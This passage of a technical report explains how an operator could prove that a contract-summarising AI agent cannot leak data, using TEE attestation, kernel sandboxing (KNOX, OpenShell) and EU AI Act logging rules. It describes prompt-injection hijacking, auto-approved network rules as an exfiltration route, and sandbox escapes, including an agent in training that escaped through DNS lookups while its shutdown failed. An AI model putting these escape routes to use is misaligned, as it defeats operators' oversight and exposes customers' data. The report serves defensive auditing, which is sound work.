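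The customer also needs to know who controls the signing key. On Google's virtual machines with AMD SEV, the forerunner of SEV-SNP, the processor only encrypts memory, and the quote comes from a virtual security chip in Google's own cloud platform. A customer who wants evidence independent of the cloud provider would need a different kind of machine. Researchers have also extracted secrets from TEEs by tampering with the hardware or measuring side effects such as timing, so the TEE belongs in the trusted base along with the kernel.

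Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a program computed a result correctly, without revealing its private inputs or requiring trust in any manufacturer. Bicakci considers them to require too much computation for large language models at present. They also would not help much with the contracts claim, because they prove facts about a calculation, not about which system calls a kernel would have refused.

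An attestation quote identifies software but does not show that the software works correctly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point about credentials based on attestation, which can show that a trusted process is running but not what it will do next. This seriously limits an operator who wants to prove that an agent behaves well. It matters less for a claim that the agent cannot perform an action, because restrictions in the kernel should hold whatever the model does. The customer then needs to know that the right kernel and launcher are running, which attestation is well suited to show.

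### Knowing what a measurement stands for

A measurement identifies a piece of software but does not describe it. If the firm tells the customer which value to expect, a match shows only that the server is running whatever software the firm measured to get that value.

The customer therefore needs the source code of the software in the virtual machine, including the launcher and the seccomp filter, and a way to connect that code to the measurement. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes, so the customer or a hired expert can compile the code and work out the expected measurement without relying on the firm. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible because build tools insert dates and folder names into their output, and one different byte changes the whole digest.

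Even then, if customers accept any version that the firm has signed, the firm could sign a version whose launcher skips the filter and use it only for one customer's contracts. The signature would be valid, and nobody else would know that this version existed.

A public log of approved versions makes it harder for the firm to hide a leaky version. Customers accept a quote only if its measurements are in the log, so the firm would have to publish the leaky version's measurements there. If the log uses a Merkle tree and outsiders compare its checkpoints, the firm cannot later remove the entry without being noticed.

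The log does not stop the firm from approving a bad version. If the faulty update of 12 January had gone through the normal release process, its measurement would have been in the log and every quote from those 40 minutes would have matched. But once somebody found the fault in the source code, a customer with a saved quote could tell whether the faulty version had been running when the quote was issued.

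### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies all of these ideas, though incompletely, in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models that are too large for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all PCC software in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log, so a server running any other software cannot decrypt the request.

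The device should check the server before it sends the data. A quote shows that one machine is running certain software, but not that its owner has no other machine. If the contracts firm already holds readable copies of the contracts, it could run an attested agent for its customers to check and an unrestricted agent beside it. Customers could prevent this by sending each contract only after encrypting it to a key inside the attested virtual machine.

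Apple also prevents PCC servers from loading new code after they start. Apple has to sign every program in advance, and a running server cannot add to the list of permitted programs. The servers have no remote shell through which an administrator could make changes. The measurements therefore remain accurate after start-up.

The contracts agent cannot follow the same rule, because its tool processes exist to run programs that the model has just written. The firm can attest the kernel and the launcher in advance, but not those programs, so the customer has to rely on restrictions that the launcher applies each time it starts a tool process.

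Outsiders can inspect PCC, with some limits. Apple publishes the compiled software of every production release, but may take up to 90 days after the release enters the log, so devices can trust a release before outside researchers can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced source code for only certain key components, so researchers cannot rebuild a whole release and have to study the rest as compiled programs. Apple supplies tools that check the log's consistency and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, and it offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on PCC.

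Attestation does not distinguish a sound release from a flawed one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in earlier PCC server software that could have leaked sensitive information. A server running that software could still have produced a valid quote.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple made the hardware, wrote the software and certified the servers, so a user who distrusted Apple had no independent signature to check.

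In 2026, Apple began running some PCC workloads on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component there that could leak user data now depends on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key should not be enough to forge it. This largely answers the objection about keys, although Apple still decides which software its devices trust. Google Cloud says that the software on the host machines is open source. When Apple announced the expansion, it said that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

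A valid signature also depends on what happened to the hardware before anyone switched it on. For its own servers, Apple takes detailed images of the components during manufacture and checks the machines again at the data centre, with an outside observer. It issues the certificates that devices require only after these checks. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined those controls, so the cryptographic evidence for PCC depends partly on an ordinary audit.

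Google runs a similar service called Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. If the contracts agent's model provider offered business customers something comparable, the harness could refuse to send prompts to any software not in the published record. The harness could then check some of what the provider does with the prompts, which the worksheet lists as out of reach.

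### Proving that a guardrail ran

PCC uses attestation to protect users' data. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to show that an agent's developer had actually run a guardrail, meaning software that checks the agent's messages or tool calls and blocks unsafe ones. A developer who offers an agent as an online service can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users otherwise have no way to tell.

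Developers usually want to keep their agents' instructions secret, so Jin and colleagues divided the software into two parts. The guardrail is in a public wrapper program, which the TEE measures as it loads. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent as secret data and passes everything the agent receives or produces through the guardrail. For each reply, the wrapper requests a quote and puts a digest of the user's message and the reply in the custom data field. The user compiles the public wrapper, compares its measurement with the one in the quote, and checks that the digest matches the conversation. The measurement doesn't include the private agent, so the user learns nothing about it.

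Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon runs these machines and signs their quotes, so a user has to trust Amazon. In one version, the agent decides when to request a quote, and the digest covers only the reply, so the proof does not connect the reply to a particular question. A dishonest developer might be able to reuse an old reply and its valid proof to answer a new question.

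Jin and colleagues tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the quote in 100 trials and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, because changing the code produced a wrong measurement, changing the quote produced an invalid signature and changing the reply produced a wrong digest. These results confirm that the parts work together correctly, but the researchers did not try to break into the enclave or exploit a flaw in the wrapper in any of these trials.

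Running inside the TEE added between 25 and 38 per cent to the time for each task:

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Replies in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Replies in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating a quote took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, because all of its software has to stay in memory. The added time and expense would be acceptable for the contracts agent, since nobody is waiting for each summary.

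Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and the 46 per cent it missed could have come with an equally valid proof. A dishonest developer can get even more unsafe content past the guardrail by searching its public code for weaknesses.

They also warn that the private agent might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, and suggest restricting it to prompts that cannot execute. The contracts agent has to execute programs, so its tool processes need a sandbox even inside a TEE. The sandbox must also hide the interface for requesting quotes. Otherwise a tool process could request a quote with its own custom data, and the hardware would sign it.

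If a customer could verify that the right seccomp filter was in force on every tool process, they would have much stronger evidence of the agent's restrictions than a proof that a safety filter such as Llama Guard had run. This is because a seccomp filter does not judge meaning, and an auditor can check every path through it.

### KNOX

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) tried to connect attestation to the kernel's restrictions. They designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing AI systems before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one. (KNOX also contains a sandbox in the technical sense, which confines a program.) Regulators need evidence of what an agent did, but its developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. KNOX runs the whole agent inside a TEE, on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100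 graphics processor, and gives the regulators a signed record.

KNOX divides the work between two models. One of them, the planner, reads the user's prompt before any untrusted text arrives and lists, in order, the tool calls the task should need. Each set of tools comes with a list of the system calls, file paths and resources it requires. KNOX combines the lists for the tools in the plan, adds what the model's own software needs, and signs the result, called a manifest.

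The executor then carries out the task. It reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text, so it may pick up hostile instructions. Whenever it proposes a tool call, a monitor compares that call with the plan and allows the call only if the tool, arguments and position in the sequence all match.

The monitor cannot observe what happens inside a tool. A compromised tool could open a socket without another tool call, for example. KNOX therefore places three limits on the executor's process before any tool runs:

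- A seccomp filter refuses every system call that is not in the manifest.
- Landlock restricts file access to the paths in the manifest.
- Resource limits cap totals such as the number of processes and the size of files.

If the plan includes neither a terminal nor a network tool, the filter blocks both starting programs and creating sockets. This is stricter than using one filter for all prompts, which would have to allow whatever any task might need.

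The limits still apply to a whole prompt rather than to each tool. Duddu and colleagues give an example in which an agent summarises a file with a terminal command and emails the result. The email tool needs sockets, so the manifest permits them, and the same filter applies to the terminal command. If that command were compromised, the filter would not stop it from uploading the file. An operator who uses both tools should run them in separate processes with separate filters.

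The contracts agent could not use KNOX's monitor as it stands. The planner would need the exact text of each Python program in advance, but the model writes the program only after reading the awkward file. The monitor would therefore block almost every program, harmless or not. The kernel's limits would have to enforce nearly all of the agent's restrictions.

KNOX records each proposed tool call and the monitor's verdict in a hash chain. It puts the chain's final link in the custom data of a quote, so one hardware signature covers the entire run. A regulator can later recalculate the chain, compare each permitted call with the manifest, and check digests of the models' weights, all without access to the weights or a connection to the developer's server.

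### How well KNOX worked

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. They turned its 333 tools into functions that return made-up responses, so no real emails were sent or purchases made. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan, as an exact comparison should. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. This check was less reliable, and with one of the three executor models it blocked only 82 per cent of the disclosures that broke the rules.

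Another test used 100 cases of forbidden system calls. The monitor alone stopped all of those that went through it and 48 per cent of those that happened inside a tool, 74 in total. These figures imply 50 cases of each kind. With the kernel's limits added, KNOX stopped all 100, including the 26 inside tools that the monitor alone had not stopped.

The comparison is good evidence that an operator should not rely on a tool-call monitor alone, but weaker evidence that the complete system has no gaps. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 per cent for attempts of the same kind. For the 50 attempts inside tools, the limit is about 6 per cent. An agent looking for a way out would also choose its attempts differently.

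KNOX's checks and signatures added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, while the models took seconds or minutes. Jin and colleagues report much higher figures, 25 to 38 per cent, because they compared an agent inside a TEE with one outside. Duddu and colleagues measured KNOX against an agent already inside one, and cite earlier benchmarks that put the overhead of the TEE itself below 7 per cent.

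### The gap in KNOX's attestation

The measurements in KNOX's quote describe the virtual machine at launch, including its kernel and the files it starts from. KNOX creates the seccomp filter later, for each prompt, and installs it on a running process, which does not change the measurements. The signed manifest lists the system calls that the filter should allow, but this is not evidence that the filter exists. Duddu and colleagues admit that the quote alone is not enough to verify that KNOX installed the filters.

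Later in the same paper, they write that for a task that needs no network, regulators can confirm the following offline:

- The manifest permitted no network calls.
- The kernel enforced this policy.
- No network access occurred, or KNOX blocked and recorded every attempt.

A verifier can use the signed manifest to confirm what the policy permitted, but not that the policy was enforced. Suppose KNOX installs the filter in one run, but in another the installation fails and KNOX carries on without it. If no tool tries to use the network, both runs produce the same measurements, the same manifest and the same kind of record, so no offline check of these can tell the runs apart.

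A regulator could rule out the unfiltered run by reading KNOX's source code to confirm that it stops whenever it fails to install a filter, provided the launch measurements cover that code. This can be a strong argument, particularly if the code is short, but it depends on a code review as well as the hardware's signature. The review is necessary because some software continues by default when it cannot apply its restrictions.

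The claim about recorded attempts has the least support. Only the monitor writes to KNOX's record, and the monitor cannot observe system calls inside a tool. When the kernel refuses such a call, the tool receives an error, but nothing in KNOX's design adds the refusal to the record. To record these refusals, KNOX would have to turn on the kernel's logging of refused calls and copy the entries into the signed record.

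### Measuring the filters as well

Duddu and colleagues propose to add the installed filter and the Landlock rules to a run-time register, and leave this for future work. The contracts agent's inspection program already reads each filter back from the kernel while the launcher pauses the process, so the firm could extend it in this way:

1. The inspection program computes a digest of the process's number and the filter's instructions.
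2. It adds the digest to the register, which changes from *r* to H(*r*, *digest*).
3. It writes the number and the instructions to the log, then releases the process.
4. When a customer sends a nonce, the firm returns a quote and the log.
5. The customer repeats the calculation over the log entries and compares the result with the register in the quote.

If the firm had deleted an entry or altered a filter in the log, the two values would differ. Root access would not let the firm hide the change, because root can add to the register but cannot undo an addition. On the day the kernel recorded 212 tool processes and the inspection program recorded only 205, the firm could not have inserted the seven missing entries in their proper places afterwards.

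The customer would still have to assume several things:

- **The register describes the filter in force.** If the launcher added a digest of the filter it was about to install, the register would look correct even when the installation failed. Reading the filter back avoids this, but the inspection program has no comparable way to read back Landlock's rules.
- **Only the inspection program can add entries.** Any other program with access to the register could add the digest of an approved filter that no process has.
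- **Every tool process goes through the launcher.** An entry for process 4127 is no evidence about a process that started some other way.
- **Nobody suspends the filter later.** Suspension does not change the register. The firm could reduce this risk by building the virtual machine without any means for an administrator to log in, as Apple does with PCC.
- **The kernel enforces the filter.** The quote shows which kernel started, not whether it has flaws.

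Knowing which kernel started lets the customer check it against published security fixes. After the kernel flaw of 14 January, the firm had until the 16th to install the fix. If a fresh quote on the 17th still showed the old kernel, the customer would know that the claim had lapsed, whether or not the firm admitted it.

The firm can also reduce how much customers have to verify. KNOX needs a new filter for each prompt because its agents do many kinds of work, but the contracts agent can use the same filter every time. The firm can include that filter in the software the TEE measures at launch, so customers would know its exact instructions in advance. They would then only need to check that the launcher always installs the filter, or stops if it cannot. The launcher is small enough for an expert to read in full.

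A quote from the virtual machine would not cover the separate firewall, so the worksheet's statement that the harness could connect only to the model provider would still depend on the network team's records. The firm could put a second set of network rules inside the measured virtual machine. Customers could then check those rules themselves, although the same kernel would enforce both those rules and the virtual machine's other restrictions.

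## Writing and judging a compliance claim

The EU's AI Act and the main standards and drafts of 2026 mostly require logging. None of them requires proof that an agent cannot perform an action. Demand for that stronger proof comes mainly from customers.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its technical requirements on high-risk systems. Zhao points out that whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as biometric identification, and Annex I lists laws on regulated products. An agent that only summarises commercial contracts may well fall outside both lists.

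The requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

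*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. An ordinary harness log might meet these requirements, even though a log that only the operator writes can never support a claim that an agent cannot perform an action.

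The cybersecurity part of Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. A contract with hidden instructions is arguably such an attempt, and a sandbox is a good way to limit the damage. But the measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so an operator could comply with a mixture of measures that make an attack harder without making any action impossible.

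The word "proof" does appear in Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes. These are the supervised test programmes for which Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for each member state to have one in operation. A company that takes part can ask the national authority for written proof of the activities it successfully carried out in the sandbox, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The authority also writes an exit report, and the company can use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act.

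Duddu and colleagues think this provision suggests a need for tamper-resistant evidence of how the model behaved. This reading is generous because the article has an official write the proof and does not mention signatures or hardware. The proof also concerns what happened in the programme. An exit report could describe a test in which the contracts agent failed to open a connection, but it would be little evidence about the firm's own server in a later month.

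Operators still have a legal reason to word their claims carefully. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for parts of the Act, order the operators it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them. The Office can appoint independent auditors to help, and it can fine an operator for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An operator that replied "the agent cannot send data" based on a settings file might be risking such a fine.

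### Standards and drafts

Two logging standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). A company that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. That presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Neither logging standard had been listed by September 2026.

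The US standards agency NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical internet standards, also published relevant drafts in 2026. The table gives the drafts' status as Zhao reported it.

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft under approval | Logging for the AI Act |
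| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft (July) | Documenting datasets and models |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft (August) | Evaluating AI systems |
| IETF AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Working-group draft (September) | How agents identify themselves and obtain permissions |

The European draft went out for comment in May and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for it, have a temporary procedure that lets some AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well.

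CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* defines some terms that are useful to anyone writing a claim. It defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness. A hash chain protects only the entries that have been written, so an operator who promises "log integrity" may be promising more than a hash chain can deliver. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so it would count as an event if the contracts agent's hourly test failed to produce a refusal. The definition also includes changes in security status, which would cover the loss of a seccomp filter. A log built to this draft could therefore hold much of the evidence for an inability claim, if the operator chose to record it.

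CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 text of the international standard, has a section on giving third parties access to logs. An outside auditor will need that access. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is less of a problem for an inability claim, because the operator knows in advance which restrictions the claim depends on.

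The American drafts leave more out. NIST AI 300-1 covers only datasets and models, so an operator could complete its whole template without mentioning a sandbox. Zhao has suggested to NIST that the template include a question about what determines whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. The AIMS draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email but not to whom. As an IETF draft, AIMS also creates no legal duty.

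### What vendors say

Some customers already want more than these documents require. According to the software company Red Hat, banks and telecommunications firms need to prove to auditors that an agent could not have accessed a particular resource, not just that it probably didn't. To meet this need, Red Hat has released a developer preview of OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents with Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces. The company writes that controls in the agent's own software can be bypassed by manipulating the agent, but controls in the kernel "cannot" be bypassed.

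VirtusLab's *Kernel-level policy enforcement*, a guide for companies that use coding agents, makes the stronger claim that an agent under such a policy "literally cannot perform prohibited operations", whatever code it runs or instructions it receives.

Most importantly, both vendors are right that a hidden instruction in a contract can change which system calls a tool process makes but not how the kernel handles them. The operator doesn't have to predict what the model will do, and the kernel refuses the same calls even if a new model is easier to fool. As VirtusLab notes, a security team can also review and test a seccomp filter, which is hardly possible with an instruction in a prompt. An operator who relies on the kernel can leave the model and all the code it writes out of the trusted base.

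This argument shows that enforcement does not depend on the model's goals or beliefs. Enforcement may still depend on the model's skill, because a more skilled model might find a flaw in the kernel. The two statements also leave out most of what an auditor would need.

| Question | Red Hat's statement | VirtusLab's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which action? | Getting past any kernel control | Anything the policy prohibits |
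| Which processes? | Those in the sandbox | Those under the policy |
| What trusted base? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whose records? | Events that OpenShell writes on the operator's platform | The operator's policy files and monitoring |

Red Hat's more specific claims also need checking. For example, the company writes under the heading of seccomp that an agent cannot run unexpected programs. A seccomp filter cannot tell which programs are expected because it cannot read their names, though Landlock can restrict which programs run by folder. The claim may be true of the whole sandbox, but an auditor who examined only the seccomp filter would not find the evidence for it.

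OpenShell's rules can also change while the agent is running. Every sandbox starts without outside access. When OpenShell blocks a connection, it returns a message showing the agent which rule is missing and where to propose one. A developer normally reviews the proposal, but an optional mode automatically approves low-risk rules that pass four checks. One checks whether the rule opens access to certain internal addresses, and the other three concern destinations for which the agent has login credentials.

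Suppose a hijacked contracts agent proposed a rule allowing access to a file-sharing site that needs no login. As Red Hat describes the checks, all four would pass, and unless the rule also produced a "security note", OpenShell would open the connection without human approval. The agent could then send the contracts out even if every kernel control worked perfectly, because the policy would have changed to allow it. The checks make sense for protecting passwords, but the contracts claim is about data. OpenShell labels each automatic approval in its event log, so an auditor can search for them. The contracts firm should turn the mode off and record that it stayed off.

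VirtusLab's statement is nearly true by definition, since a prohibited operation is one that the policy stops. The guide also makes a narrower claim, that a process cannot open network connections if its list of allowed calls omits socket creation. This claim is much better because it names an action and a mechanism. It is correct about new sockets if the kernel works, but it does not cover connections the process inherits. The phrase "literally cannot" also leaves out the guide's warning that data can escape through permitted network calls and name lookups, and its advice to assume that the sandbox will eventually fail.

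An agent can also get around a sandbox without breaking it. VirtusLab describes a series of sandbox escapes involving popular coding agents, which Pillar Security published in July 2026. In each case, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later read. None of the escapes involved a direct attack on the sandbox.

A record of what an agent did cannot show which restrictions were in force. Yet the guide recommends pairing kernel controls with Dapr, software that keeps tamper-evident records of an agent's actions during a run, and calls the result "an auditable proof" that the controls held.

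Outsiders often have too little information to test such statements. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder tried to score the sandbox from OpenAI's July 2026 incident on a public scale that runs from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. Kernel limits that nobody can undo, such as seccomp filters, score 3. The attempt mostly failed because the public account called the computing environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and did not describe the limits on files.

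The scale is useful for getting a vendor to specify what kind of "cannot" it means. But a score describes a design, and the scores for the 26 products were based almost entirely on documentation. If the contracts harness mistakenly left its connection to the model provider open, its sandbox would still have the same score.

### The evidence file

The firm can collect its evidence for the contracts claim in one file.

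| Part | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The worksheet, with a decision rule that the auditor accepted before January | Operations team |
| Routes | Every known way out, what closes it, and a mark against any route with only one safeguard | Operations team, with additions from the outside tester |
| Filter | The approved instructions and the verdict for every system call number | Operations team; an outside expert repeats the analysis |
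| Live state | One entry per tool process, with its filter, capabilities, namespaces and open descriptors | Inspection program |
| Tests | Each attempt to send data, its control and the software versions | Outside tester |
| Logs | Model and tool calls; process starts, refusals and dropped entries; outgoing connections; copies of prompts | Harness; kernel; firewall; model provider |
| Attestation | Signed quotes, the expected measurements and the matching source code | Processor, in reply to a customer's random number |
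| Assumptions | The trusted base, the exclusions and the two-day limit for installing security fixes | Operations team |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, and the events that end the claim sooner | Operations team |

A smaller file takes less work to compile, but it supports weaker wording. For example, suppose eight tool processes started without a seccomp filter during the 40-minute fault caused by the 12 January update, while the rest of the sandbox kept working.

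**Configuration and a signed log.** The settings list the filter for the whole month because the faulty update changed the launcher but not the settings. The harness's log contains no upload and has a valid signature. The correct verdict is undecidable because nothing in this file shows which restrictions any process had, although a customer would find nothing wrong with it. VirtusLab's checklist for this level of security lists only the configuration as evidence for kernel policy.

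The file now includes the outside tester's results, the inspection program's entries, and the kernel and firewall records. The hourly test would have missed the fault, because it ran at 10:00 and 11:00 and the filter was missing from 10:10 to 10:50. The inspection program would have recorded eight processes without a filter. Its entries would also show that those processes had separate namespaces and no extra descriptors, so every listed route stayed closed. The auditor can report that the claim held during the fault.

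That verdict is enough for the firm's own management and for customers who trust its administrators. Other customers have reason to doubt it, because the operations team could have invented the inspection entries.

The firm adds attestation of the filters by moving the agent into a trusted execution environment, where the inspection program adds a digest of each filter to a hardware register. The operations team can no longer alter the record before the 11:00 checkpoint. A customer can establish which kernel and launcher the machine loaded, and which filter each inspected process had. For Landlock and the namespaces, the customer must still rely on an expert's reading of the launcher's code, because the register covers only the filters.

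Attestation makes the evidence harder to fake but doesn't strengthen the sandbox, so a firm with a limited budget should pay for the tests and the second writer first.

| Wording | Configuration and signed log | Tests and second writer added | Attested filters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have set up the agent's programs to have no network access." | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "In January, the contracts server connected to no outside machine except the model provider's." | Not supported | Supported, if the reader trusts the network team | No change |
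| "Every tool process started with the approved filter, except eight on 12 January." | Not supported | Supported, if the reader trusts the operations team | Supported, if the reader trusts the processor's maker and the reviewed code |
| The claim in the worksheet | Not supported | Supported, if the reader trusts both teams and accepts the assumptions | Supported with less trust in the operations team; the part about the harness still depends on the network team |
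| "The agent literally cannot send the contracts anywhere." | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

Evidence cannot support the last wording, because the harness sends contract text to the model provider every day. That wording also makes no exception for covert channels or for employees who forward a summary.

Few customers will read the worksheet, so the firm needs a short public version that keeps the main conditions. With the second file, it could write: "In January 2027, the programs our agent wrote to read your contracts had no known way to send data off our server. Our own software sent contract text only to our model provider. This statement assumes that our administrators kept honest records and that the agent found no unknown flaw in Linux. It does not cover hidden signals, such as timing, or what people do with the summaries."

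### Questions for the auditor

The order of the questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. **What could not happen, in which processes and during what period?** If the operator can't answer this, there is nothing to audit yet.
2. **What would count as proof that the claim is false?** Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule before they examine any records. Otherwise the operator can argue afterwards that an awkward record doesn't count.
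3. **Which version of the policy was in force, and who or what could change it?** This includes any automatic approval of new permissions.
4. **Which routes are on the list, and who tried to add to it?** Somebody outside the operations team should have looked for missing ones.
5. **What closes each route?** The auditor should start with those that have only one safeguard. For the contracts agent, that means inherited connections.
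6. **What happens if a restriction fails to install?** The auditor should break one on a test machine and watch whether the launcher stops.
7. **What restrictions did the running processes have?** The number of inspection entries should match the number of processes that started.
8. **Did each test have a control, and did the tester try each safeguard with the others removed?**
9. **Who wrote each record, and who could have altered it?** The auditor should get each one directly from its writer where possible, and compare them.
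10. **What does the hardware's signature cover?** It may cover the filter itself or only the software that was supposed to install it.
11. **Which assumptions have failed since the claim began?** Published kernel flaws are the most likely case.
12. **Does the public wording go further than the verdict?** A sound file can sit behind a misleading sentence on a website.

If the verdict is undecidable because somebody lost a log, Zhao recommends that the auditor report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

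### When to withdraw the claim

Some events show that the claim was false in the past, and the firm then has to tell the customers who relied on it. Other events mean only that the firm can no longer make the claim.

| Event | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| A record shows a covered process with an open route | Withdraw the claim for the whole month, even if no data left |
| A tool process has no inspection entry, and no other record shows its restrictions | Withdraw the claim as undecidable unless the missing record turns up |
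| The hourly test produces no refusal | Suspend the claim until somebody finds out whether the filter, the logging or the test failed |
| The firm has not installed a relevant security fix within two days | Let the claim lapse from the end of the second day |
| A flaw becomes public before a fix exists | Let the claim lapse at once, unless another limit blocks the same route |
| The kernel, launcher, harness, filter or model changes | Review the evidence before continuing |
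| Somebody turns on the provider's web tools, or a program starts copying summaries off the server | Withdraw the claim from that moment, because the policy no longer holds |
| Researchers break the trusted execution environment, or a signing key leaks | Fall back to the wording that the file supports without attestation |
| Somebody discovers a route that is not on the list | Suspend the claim and test the route; if it was open, withdraw the claim for the whole month |

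An incident at another company may reveal a route that an operator missed. According to VirtusLab, OpenAI disclosed on 26 September 2026 that an agent in training had escaped its sandbox by sending data out in name lookups. Monitoring caught part of the escape, but the automatic shutdown failed. Any operator whose list of routes omitted name lookups had reason to suspend its claim that day and test that route.
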